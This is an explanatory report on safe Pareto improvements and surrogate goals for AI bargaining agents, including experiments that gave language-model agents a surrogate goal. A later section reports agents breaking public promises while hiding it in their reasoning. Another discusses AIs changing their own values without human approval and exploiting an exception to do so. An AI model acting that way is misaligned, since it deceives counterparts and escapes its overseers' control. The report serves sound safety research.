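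DiGiovanni and his colleagues solve part of this problem by giving each player a second program, which lists the outcomes that player would accept after a clash. If the lists overlap, a rule fixed in advance selects an outcome from the overlap that can't be improved for both players at once. The players have no reason to argue over this rule, because they can get the same result under a different rule by changing their lists.

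How much the lists can guarantee depends on the Pareto meet minimum, which is each player's payoff from the efficient outcome it likes least. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off. In the Scheduling Game, slots 1 and 2 are efficient, and each player gets a payoff of 1 from the one it likes less, so the Pareto meet minimum is 1 for each player. Slot 3 also gives each player 1.

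A player can add outcomes to its list without encouraging its counterpart to hold out for more, as long as those outcomes give the counterpart no more than this minimum. Suppose the second player's list includes slot 1, which is worth 1 to it, because a meeting there is better than none. If the first player also offers a coin toss between slots 1 and 2, worth 2 to each player, the second player can remove slot 1 from its list and get 2 instead of 1. If the first player offers only outcomes worth 1 to the second player, the second player gains nothing by removing slot 1.

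Each player's list must also depend on the other player's program. If a player always listed slot 3, the selection rule might choose it when the player could have had something better. So a player adds such outcomes only when they improve on what it would otherwise have got from that counterpart. If both players do this, and neither expects to be punished for it, each is sure to get at least the Pareto meet minimum.

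*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a summary of this work by Macé and colleagues, illustrates the result with a war. Aliceland and Bobbesia can divide a territory worth 100 however they like, but if they fail to agree, they fight a war in which each loses 50. The worst peaceful outcome for either country is that the other takes everything, so the Pareto meet minimum is 0 for each. The countries could reach it by, for example, leaving the territory empty.

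Suppose Bobbesia knows that Aliceland will insist on the whole territory. Without a fallback, Bobbesia gives in, because getting nothing is better than losing 50. It still gains nothing by refusing if the fallback is worth 0, but it would refuse if the fallback were worth 30. Keeping the fallback at the Pareto meet minimum therefore gives a country no reason to resist a demand it would have accepted without a fallback.

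This argument is less convincing when a country does not know what the other will demand. In the Scheduling Game, suppose the first player thinks there is an 80% chance that the second will insist on slot 2 and a 20% chance that it will choose slot 1. Without renegotiation, the first player should choose slot 2, which is worth 0.8 on average, compared with 0.6 for insisting on slot 1. If renegotiation replaces every missed meeting with slot 3, choosing slot 2 is worth 1 and insisting on slot 1 is worth 1.4. Insisting now never leaves the first player worse off than giving way, so it has no reason to give way. If the second player then insists on slot 2, it gets 1 instead of the 3 it would have had without renegotiation.

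Macé and colleagues therefore include another condition in their explanation, that each country bargains the same way with and without the fallback, or at least offers the fallback only to counterparts that bargain this way. A country that raised its demands because of the fallback would then lose it.

Even when the guarantee works, it saves each country only 50 in the war example, and an equal split would give each another 50. The summary also shows that no payoff above the minimum is certain. If each country is nearly sure that the other will accept its favourite outcome as the replacement for war, neither lists anything better for the other than the minimum, and both end up with the minimum.

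The guarantee also helps only if conflict is worse than giving in completely. In Fearon's example from the first section, fighting over $100 is worth $30 to each party. Giving in completely would be worth nothing, so a fallback at the Pareto meet minimum would not improve on fighting. The method is much better suited to disputes that could end in catastrophe for both sides, such as nuclear war, than to ordinary wars or strikes.

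### Exploiting an unconditional fallback

The paper's second program lacks the protective condition. As Finnveden pointed out, it offers the fallback to any counterpart that uses the same kind of program, however short that counterpart's list is. The counterpart then has little to lose by keeping its list short.

Suppose the second player in the Scheduling Game can get 2 by listing the coin toss, which it is sure the first player would accept. It could instead hold out for slot 2, which is worth 3 if the first player's list includes it. Without a fallback, holding out leads to no meeting if the first player's list omits slot 2, so it is the better choice only if the chance that the list includes slot 2 is above two-thirds. If the first player will always fall back to slot 3, the second player gets 1 even when holding out fails, so holding out is the better choice whenever that chance is above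 one-half.

The paper's proof rules this out by assuming that players believe nobody will shorten a list in response to the fallback. That assumption is hard to defend when a player would benefit from shortening their list. The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts the criticism and expects that making the fallback conditional would solve the problem. The first player would offer slot 3 only if the second player's list were no shorter than it would have been without that offer. The Center says it still has to confirm formally that this works.

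### When one side commits first

The proofs also assume that the players commit simultaneously and independently. If one AI announces its program first, the other can choose its own default after seeing whether that program will renegotiate, so participation independence no longer holds automatically. An AI might also announce its program early to influence the other's choice. DiGiovanni and his colleagues add that the first AI's choice could reveal private information. For example, its willingness to renegotiate might suggest that it has a lot to lose from conflict.

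Macé and colleagues describe unpublished work on this case. Each player uses the default it would have used if the other had been unwilling to renegotiate, and renegotiates only with counterparts whose defaults meet the same standard. An AI that responded to the first mover's program by raising its demand from 50% to 60% would not meet this standard, so the first mover would not renegotiate with it after a clash. Players have an incentive to follow this policy, but only under stronger assumptions about their beliefs than in the simultaneous case.

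The players' choices may also not be independent even if neither player can see the other's program. Two copies of the same AI system would probably make similar choices, so each could treat its own decision as evidence about the other's. The proof covers only players who ignore this evidence or think it is negligible.

The Center has found in other unpublished work that the main argument does not seem to need simultaneous commitment, but it has yet to check this precisely. The answer affects when developers should act, because if an SPI is harder to agree on after one side has committed, a developer that waits could lose the chance to agree on one.

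### Checking what an agent would have done

An AI that rewards only counterparts who have not raised their demands has to know what those counterparts would have done in other circumstances. In the model this is easy, because a program can read its counterpart's code and work out how it would respond to any other program. Real negotiators are rarely so transparent, but DiGiovanni and his colleagues mention two existing or proposed approximations. Countries could pass climate laws that bind them only if other countries' laws contain certain terms, and blockchain contracts can be written to carry out a transaction only if another contract does the same.

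Such documents could show how a party will respond to different counterparts, which helps with participation independence. But foreknowledge independence requires knowing what demand the party would have written into them if it had expected its counterpart not to participate, and the documents could not show that. An insurer would have the same problem if it tried to hold a bargainer to the demand the bargainer would have made without insurance.

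The Center suggests that surrogate goals might make this easier. A developer could give an AI a surrogate goal and leave all the bargaining to it. The counterpart would then only need to verify that the AI had the goal, because an AI that really cared about threats against that goal would have its own reason not to provoke them. But this works only if the developer has not already made decisions that affect the AI's demands.

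### The justification gap and the order of commitments

Caspar Oesterheld has identified a more basic problem, which he calls a gap in the theoretical justification for SPIs. An SPI guarantees that a strategy does better with the change than without it, but not that the changed strategy does better than a completely different one.

Suppose Aliceland plans to leave a dispute to a cautious commission. An SPI that replaces armies with unarmed delegations would make this plan safer. But Aliceland could instead appoint a general who will never back down. If Bobbesia would give in to the general, Aliceland might prefer the general even to a commission with the SPI. The proof that the SPI improves on the original commission does not help Aliceland choose between the two. Bobbesia can reason the same way, and two generals might then start the war that the SPI was meant to prevent.

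One possible answer is an SPI that works for every original strategy. Aliceland could add a renegotiation program to the general's instructions as easily as to the commission's, and under the assumptions above it would prefer to do so. No strategy would then have to count as the natural starting point. DiGiovanni and his colleagues pursue this kind of answer. Even with such an SPI, Aliceland could still prefer the general to the commission because renegotiation has made war less harmful, so the question of foreknowledge independence remains.

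Another answer is to split the decision into stages, which Oesterheld discusses as "decision factorization". According to the Center, he advises adopting the surrogate goal before deciding on any other commitments, so that Aliceland's government would still have something to lose from a clash when it chose between the commission and the general. The Center thinks this order is more likely to be essential if counterparts insist on foreknowledge independence.

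Developers could also rule out surrogate goals by accident. The Center's example is a company that forbids its AI from changing its own values without human approval, to guard against misalignment. If a war between AIs wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. The Center suggests allowing an exception for surrogate goals when the AI has no way to consult a human. The exception would have to be narrow, because an AI that wanted to change its values for other reasons could try to exploit it.

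### Refusing unfair offers some of the time

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a way to discourage high demands without knowing what the other side would have done in different circumstances. An agent decides what division it considers fair and always accepts an offer at least that good. It sometimes accepts a worse offer, but with a probability low enough that the other side gains nothing by making it.

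Suppose two agents are dividing 10, and the responder considers 5 each fair. The proposer demands 6 and offers 4. If the responder accepts with probability p and a refusal leaves both with nothing, the proposer earns 6p on average. This equals the fair share of 5 when p is five-sixths, or about 83%. The responder therefore accepts slightly less often, so the proposer earns slightly less on average by demanding 6 than by demanding 5. The table shows the results at the break-even point.

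| Proposer's demand | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's average payoff | Responder's average payoff | Average loss from failed deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 83% | 5 | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| 7 | 71% | 5 | 2.14 | 2.86 |
| 8 | 63% | 5 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 50% | 5 | 0 | 5 |

A proposer that understands this rule and cares only about its average payoff will demand 5, and no deals will fail. The rule also prevents fewer deals than refusing every unfair offer, which would prevent all deals between agents with slightly different ideas of fairness. But some deals still fail when agents sincerely disagree about what is fair. A proposer that considers 6 its fair share may keep asking for it, and then at least one deal in six fails. If the responder also thinks its fair share is 6, it will accept an offer of 4 no more than two-thirds of the time.

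The responder must commit to refusing whenever its lottery calls for refusal. When that happens, it would still do better to accept the 4, and a proposer that expected it to accept would demand 6 every time. Programs that can read each other's code could solve this problem, provided they can also verify that the lottery is fair.

In 2013, Yudkowsky published a procedure for agents with different ideas of fairness. According to *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, this procedure also guarantees the Pareto meet minimum if everyone uses it, but Yudkowsky did not prove that each agent would choose to use it.

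A safeguard means the responder has to refuse high demands more often. Suppose two sides are dividing 10, and an SPI gives each side 2 after a failed deal instead of nothing. If the responder still accepts a demand of 6 five times in six, the proposer gets 5.33 on average by making it, which is more than the 5 from an equal split. To remove that gain, the responder must refuse at least one time in four. Each refusal now wastes 6 instead of 10, but refusals are more frequent, so the average loss falls only from 1.67 to 1.5.

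## Surrogate goals in language-model agents

The programs in the previous section follow their code exactly. Most current AI agents run on large language models, which learn from text and may answer the same question differently each time. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a model can adopt a surrogate goal. They knew of no earlier experiment on surrogate goals or SPIs.

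The surrogate goal was to stop people from burning their own money. Suppose a rival plans to threaten to spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob, the agent's principal, unless he leaves the local market. The rival could threaten to burn the $100 instead.

For this to work, the agent has to give in to both threats equally often. If it gives in to the threat of advertisements 25% of the time, it should do the same for the threat of burning money. Oesterheld and colleagues considered also making the agent less willing to give in to ordinary threats, so that threateners would prefer the harmless threat. They left this out because some threateners might ignore the surrogate goal, perhaps through incompetence, and would then face an agent that no longer bargained as Bob wanted. They also thought that exact matching was harder, and that methods that achieved it would be easy to adapt.

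### The scenarios

The researchers had GPT-4 draft 101 scenarios on topics ranging from shoplifting to military coups. People then reviewed each scenario twice and corrected most. In one, a restaurant owner refuses to buy an advertisement in a fraudulent business directory. The company behind it threatens to spread damaging rumours about his restaurant or, in the surrogate version, to burn as much money as spreading the rumours would cost.

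Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, such as a threat to spend the money on pineapple pizzas. The agent should ignore these threats. Without this check, a model that gave in to every threat would seem to have adopted the surrogate goal perfectly.

In each scenario, the model had to recommend either giving in or refusing. The researchers collected 20 answers per scenario to estimate how often it would recommend giving in.

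Oesterheld and colleagues had to change how the models responded to threats before adding the surrogate goal. Some models seemed inclined never to give in, which would have made the task trivial, because a model that ignores all threats already treats them alike. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to real ones. The researchers suggest this is because people seldom make pointless threats in the text that models learn from. If someone in that text threatens to bake nine very salty loaves of bread, they probably have a reason to think the other person would mind.

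The researchers therefore told the models to give in to severe and credible threats, and to ignore any threat that would not harm the user. So the experiment tests whether a surrogate goal can preserve a bargaining policy that the researchers partly designed, and provides little evidence about how language models respond to threats without such instructions.

### Four ways to give a model a surrogate goal

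The simplest method was a prompt, written instructions that the model reads before the scenario. The prompt explained surrogate goals and instructed the model to treat a threat to burn $1,000 exactly like a threat to spend $1,000 on harming the user. It also gave examples of what counted as a threat to burn money, such as "I'll burn my money if you don't do as I say", and what didn't, such as a letter that had caught fire with $1,000 inside.

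This prompt partly contradicted the standard instructions, which told the model to ignore harmless threats. The researchers stated that the new instructions took precedence, but the contradiction may still have made the task harder.

They did not include examples of complete answers to surrogate threats, because the right answer depends on how the model already behaves. If a model gives in to ordinary threats a quarter of the time, a single example of giving in would be misleading. Four examples, three of them refusals, might work for that model but not for another.

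The second method, fine-tuning, means training an existing model further on examples of the desired behaviour. The researchers asked a model about an ordinary threat and recorded its reasoning and decision. They then trained it to give the same answer to the corresponding threat to burn money. The training worked surprisingly well, even though some of these answers must have been odd, since they discussed rumours or advertisements that the new question didn't mention.

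The researchers also tried training on answers from GPT-4, a stronger model. GPT-4 gave in at different rates than the original model, so they discarded some of its answers to match the original rates. For example, if the original model gave in twice in ten cases, they kept two answers in which GPT-4 gave in for every eight in which it refused. Training a model on its own answers still worked better.

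The researchers did all the fine-tuning on GPT-3.5 in April 2024. In the main version, they trained the model on 69 scenarios and tested it on the other 32. The other methods also used older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The scores therefore do not measure current models, which may follow the simple prompt much more easily.

The two remaining methods divide the task into three steps and run the model on each step in a separate context that contains only the text for that step. They differ only in the middle step, where the fourth method uses a version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on 71 of the scenarios.

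### Hiding the surrogate threat

Oesterheld and colleagues worried that a model might give in less often if it knew that a threat was harmless, much as Kovarik's caravan has less reason to give in once the bandits carry toy guns. The style of a long explanation of surrogate goals could also influence the answer. After reading about game theory, a model may write more like a game theorist, whatever it would normally have recommended.

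The three-step method withholds this information from the model when it decides. In one of the researchers' examples, a bestselling author threatens to burn $500,000 unless a publisher adds $300,000 to the budget for promoting the author's books.

| Step | What the model sees | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The original scenario and a checklist | A finding that the author is threatening to burn the author's own money |
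| Translation | The original scenario and instructions for rewriting it | A scenario in which the author threatens to leave the publisher, at a cost to the author of $500,000 |
| Response | Only the rewritten scenario and the standard instructions | A recommendation to give in or refuse |

The publisher then applies the recommendation to the author's actual threat. If the model recommends refusing, the author may burn the money, but the publisher keeps its bestselling series. If the detection step finds no threat to burn money, the model answers the original text as usual.

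If detection and translation were perfect, the model would give in to both kinds of threat equally often, because it would be answering the same question in both cases. A long chain of reasoning in a single context could not guarantee this, because the model would still see the original threat when it decided.

The experiment does not show whether the separation itself makes a difference. The three-step method also breaks a hard task into easier parts, which might have helped in a single context too, but the researchers did not test that version. The fine-tuned models directly saw the threat to burn money and still responded much as they did to ordinary threats. So a surrogate threat does not have to be hidden from a model for the model to take it seriously, at least after suitable training.

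Separation might also become less effective if many agents used it. A model with information about the method could treat a threat as a possible translation that would harm nobody. To guarantee the original behaviour, the model would have to respond as if every threat were real. Kovarik found it hard to imagine human institutions making a similar promise.

### Measuring the difference

For each scenario, the researchers compared how often a model with the surrogate goal gave in to the surrogate threat with how often the same model without that goal gave in to the ordinary threat. They squared the difference and averaged the squares over the scenarios. An average of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about three percentage points.

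Chance makes this measure too high. Suppose a model gives in to both threats exactly 25% of the time. In two samples of 20 answers, it might give in four times to one threat and seven times to the other. The squared difference would average about 0.019, equivalent to a gap of almost 14 percentage points, even though the true gap is zero. The researchers therefore estimated how much of the squared difference came from chance and subtracted it. This makes the measure correct on average, but an individual estimate can fall below zero. If the model gave in exactly five times in each sample, the estimate would be about −0.02.

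Squaring also hides whether the agent gives in to surrogate threats too often or too rarely, which matters to a threatener. Suppose a threatener demands $1,000, would have to spend $100 to carry out either kind of threat, and faces an agent that gives in to ordinary threats 80% of the time. An ordinary threat is then worth $780 to the threatener on average. The squared difference is 0.01 whether the agent gives in to surrogate threats 70% or 90% of the time. At 70%, a surrogate threat is worth $670, so the threatener will go on making ordinary ones. At 90%, it is worth $890, and the agent's principal will lose more to extortion.

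Even a small error could matter. If the agent gave in to surrogate threats 77% of the time, the ordinary threat would be worth $33 more to the threatener. Making the agent give in to ordinary threats slightly less often, as Oesterheld and colleagues suggested, would correct this.

### Results and side effects

Fine-tuning came closest to making the models respond the same way to the two kinds of threat. The three-step method did almost as well, and the simple prompt did much worse. The ranking was the same for all the models, but GPT-3.5 often refused to do the translation, which left usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The version with a fine-tuned translator also did better than the simple prompt.

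A surrogate goal should not change anything else the agent does. Fine-tuning and the three-step method barely changed responses to ordinary threats, while the simple prompt changed them considerably. The first two methods also did well with pointless threats, but the effect of the simple prompt varied by model.

The researchers also worried that an agent might start protecting money from fire when nobody was making a threat. For example, it might waste resources campaigning against an art installation in which people burn banknotes. They tested this with 1,216 further scenarios in which somebody planned to burn money or might burn it by accident.

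| Method | Responses to surrogate threats | Responses to ordinary threats | Change in behaviour when money might burn without a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Poor match | Changed considerably | Just over 5%, or more than 10% if the model did not reason first |
| Fine-tuning | Best match | Almost unchanged | About 9% |
| Three steps | Close second | Almost unchanged | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |

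Oesterheld and colleagues thought that a change of more than 10% would be unacceptable in most circumstances. They preferred the three-step method overall because it had the fewest side effects. When the detection step finds no surrogate threat, the model receives the same question it would have received without the surrogate goal.

The simple prompt also lowered some models' scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Claude 3 Opus did much worse, apparently because it refused more of the questions. GPT-4, a similarly capable model, did not do much worse on these tests, but the prompt made it refuse far more often when the researchers asked whether it agreed with statements about goals and values. The other methods had little or no effect on the standard tests.

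### A tougher agent would pass the same test

The three-step method can hide a surrogate threat from the model that responds, but the principal still knows about it. A principal who chooses the agent's standard instructions may make them tougher because of the surrogate goal. The experiment could not detect this because it kept the standard instructions fixed.

Continuing the example above with invented numbers, suppose the threatener demands $1,000 and would spend $100 to carry out a threat. If carried out, an ordinary threat would do the principal $5,000 of harm and a surrogate threat would do none. The principal can instruct the agent to be cautious, in which case it gives in to 80% of threats, or tough, in which case it gives in to 20%. Either way, the agent treats the two kinds of threat identically.

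| Instructions | Principal's average loss from an ordinary threat | Principal's average loss from a surrogate threat | Threatener's average gain from either threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | $1,800 | $800 | $780 |
| Tough | $4,200 | $200 | $120 |

A surrogate goal changes the principal's best choice from the cautious instructions to the tough ones, and threateners then carry out 80% of their threats instead of 20%. The tough agent would still have an error of zero on the researchers' measure.

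The threatener gains $120 from each threat instead of $780, so the surrogate goal is no longer threatener-neutral in Baumann's sense. The principal also takes a risk, because some threateners may still make ordinary threats. If one in ten does, the tough instructions cost the principal $600 on average and the cautious ones cost $900. The principal should therefore choose the tough instructions, even though they raise the chance that a threat ends in real harm from 2% to 8%. Cautious instructions are better only if more than one threat in five is ordinary.

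Separating the model's contexts does not solve this problem, which is the one that foreknowledge independence addresses.

### Threats that are hard to translate

No threatener took part in the experiment. Each threat was fixed text. The model gave a single answer and could not make a counter-offer or an opening demand. The dataset can also produce versions in which the threatener argues that the target should care about burning money, but the published results do not include them.

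In real disputes, an agent can do more than give in or refuse. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a business facing negative advertisements might run positive ones in reply. A threat to burn money has no obvious equivalent response, since there is no damage to repair. An ordinary threat might also draw in a third party that would not care about burned money. In either case it is unclear how the agent should respond, and so how to train or test it.

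Translation also requires a judgment about how much harm the threatener could have done. The publisher's case is simple because the author had an obvious alternative that would have cost $500,000. But someone with $500,000 and no good way to harm the publisher could also threaten to burn the money. If the translator turned this into a serious threat, the surrogate goal would expose the publisher to extortion it would not otherwise have faced. An agent that used the method outside an experiment would need to reject such threats, and threateners would have a reason to exaggerate the harm they could otherwise have done.

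Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that future experiments could measure how much other agents extract with surrogate threats and with ordinary ones. Experimenters would then not need to define the correct response in advance, and they would also see which threats the other agents prefer to make when they have a choice.

### Whether a counterpart would believe it

The experiment did not test whether a threatener would believe that the agent cares about burned money, and the agent's own assurance may be weak evidence that it does. Shi (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, found that language-model agents broke public promises in about 56.6% of scenarios. When they did, most of the models usually did not state in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise, so a counterpart that could read the reasoning might still have missed the breach.

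These were promises about the agents' future actions, and a surrogate goal built into an agent by training or by surrounding software may be more reliable. In the three-step method, ordinary code passes the text from one step to the next, and a counterpart could inspect that code more easily than it could work out what fine-tuning had done to a model. The counterpart could also run the detection and translation steps on its own examples. However, it would have to check that the principal used the same system in the real negotiation and had not made the standard instructions tougher beforehand.

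### Evidence on negotiators' demands

Other experiments have studied how hard language models bargain. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), language-model agents, Bayesian agents and 216 people played the same trading game. Each player tried to profit by trading coloured chips, without knowing what the chips were worth to the others. The Bayesian agents, which used probability calculations to choose their offers, bargained aggressively and earned the most.

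This matters for moral hazard because people who deploy negotiating agents will tend to choose those that earn more. Aggressive agents could then become more common without anyone intending to exploit a safeguard, as happened with the merchants who copied the most profitable caravans. But all three groups faced the same randomly chosen sets of chips, so the comparison shows how different kinds of bargainer behave in the same situation, not whether any of them would demand more if they lost less by failing to agree.

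Neither this trading game nor the surrogate-goal experiment measures the moral hazard of a safeguard. A direct test could ask pairs of language-model agents to divide $100 and assign them at random to three groups:

| Group | Payoff to each side if they fail to agree | What the agents know when they set their demands |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | $0 | Failure will leave them with nothing |
| Known safeguard | $40 | Failure will leave them with $40 |
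| Hidden safeguard | $40 | They expect failure to leave them with nothing |

If the agents demanded more with the known safeguard than with none, cheaper conflict would have raised their demands. The average payoff with the hidden safeguard would show how much they could gain if their demands stayed the same. Subtracting the average payoff with the known safeguard would then give the cost of the moral hazard. For example, if pairs without a safeguard failed to agree 20% of the time and otherwise divided the whole $100, their joint payoff would average $80. A hidden safeguard that left pairs with $80 when they failed to agree would raise the average to $96. If the known safeguard raised the failure rate to 50%, the average would be $90, so higher demands would have cost the pair $6 of the possible $16 gain.

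The test would also need a stage in which principals choose between cautious and tough instructions for their agents. Some principals would learn about the safeguard before choosing, and others only afterwards. Even if an agent makes the same demands with and without a safeguard, its principal might respond to the safeguard by switching to a tougher agent. Testing the agents alone would miss that change, just as testing the lawyers in Oesterheld's example would not show which lawyers the clients hired.

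### Tests for commitments that rule out SPIs

Agents could also lose the chance to use an SPI by making an incompatible commitment, such as binding a successor to a fixed demand whatever the other side proposes. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models make or recommend such commitments, including when a user asks for them.

The Center also wants to test whether models suggest an SPI when one would clearly help, and whether they look for relevant information before a high-stakes decision. Other tests concern errors of understanding, such as misjudging whether a proposal is an SPI, rejecting one out of confusion about the other side's incentives, or being too confident about questions on which experts disagree. It plans to begin with simple conversations and move on to negotiations between agents that can delegate to other agents.

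An agent may have good reason to refuse an SPI that would encourage higher demands, so the tests have to distinguish sound refusals from confused ones. The Center plans to focus on unambiguous failures.

The work is still at an early stage. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) mentions a brief report on initial tests of whether models will make commitments that unwisely rule out SPIs, but gives no figures. It also says that a lack of staff is limiting the research. DiGiovanni's *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (2026) sets out a workflow for further tests and a rough account of which failures should count as unambiguous.

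The Center expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and it is unsure how well findings from today's models will apply to future ones. Its researchers report anecdotally that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs, even with a lot of background material. They also warn against training models to avoid commitments in general, because a model that always delayed committing might fail to make the commitments an SPI requires.
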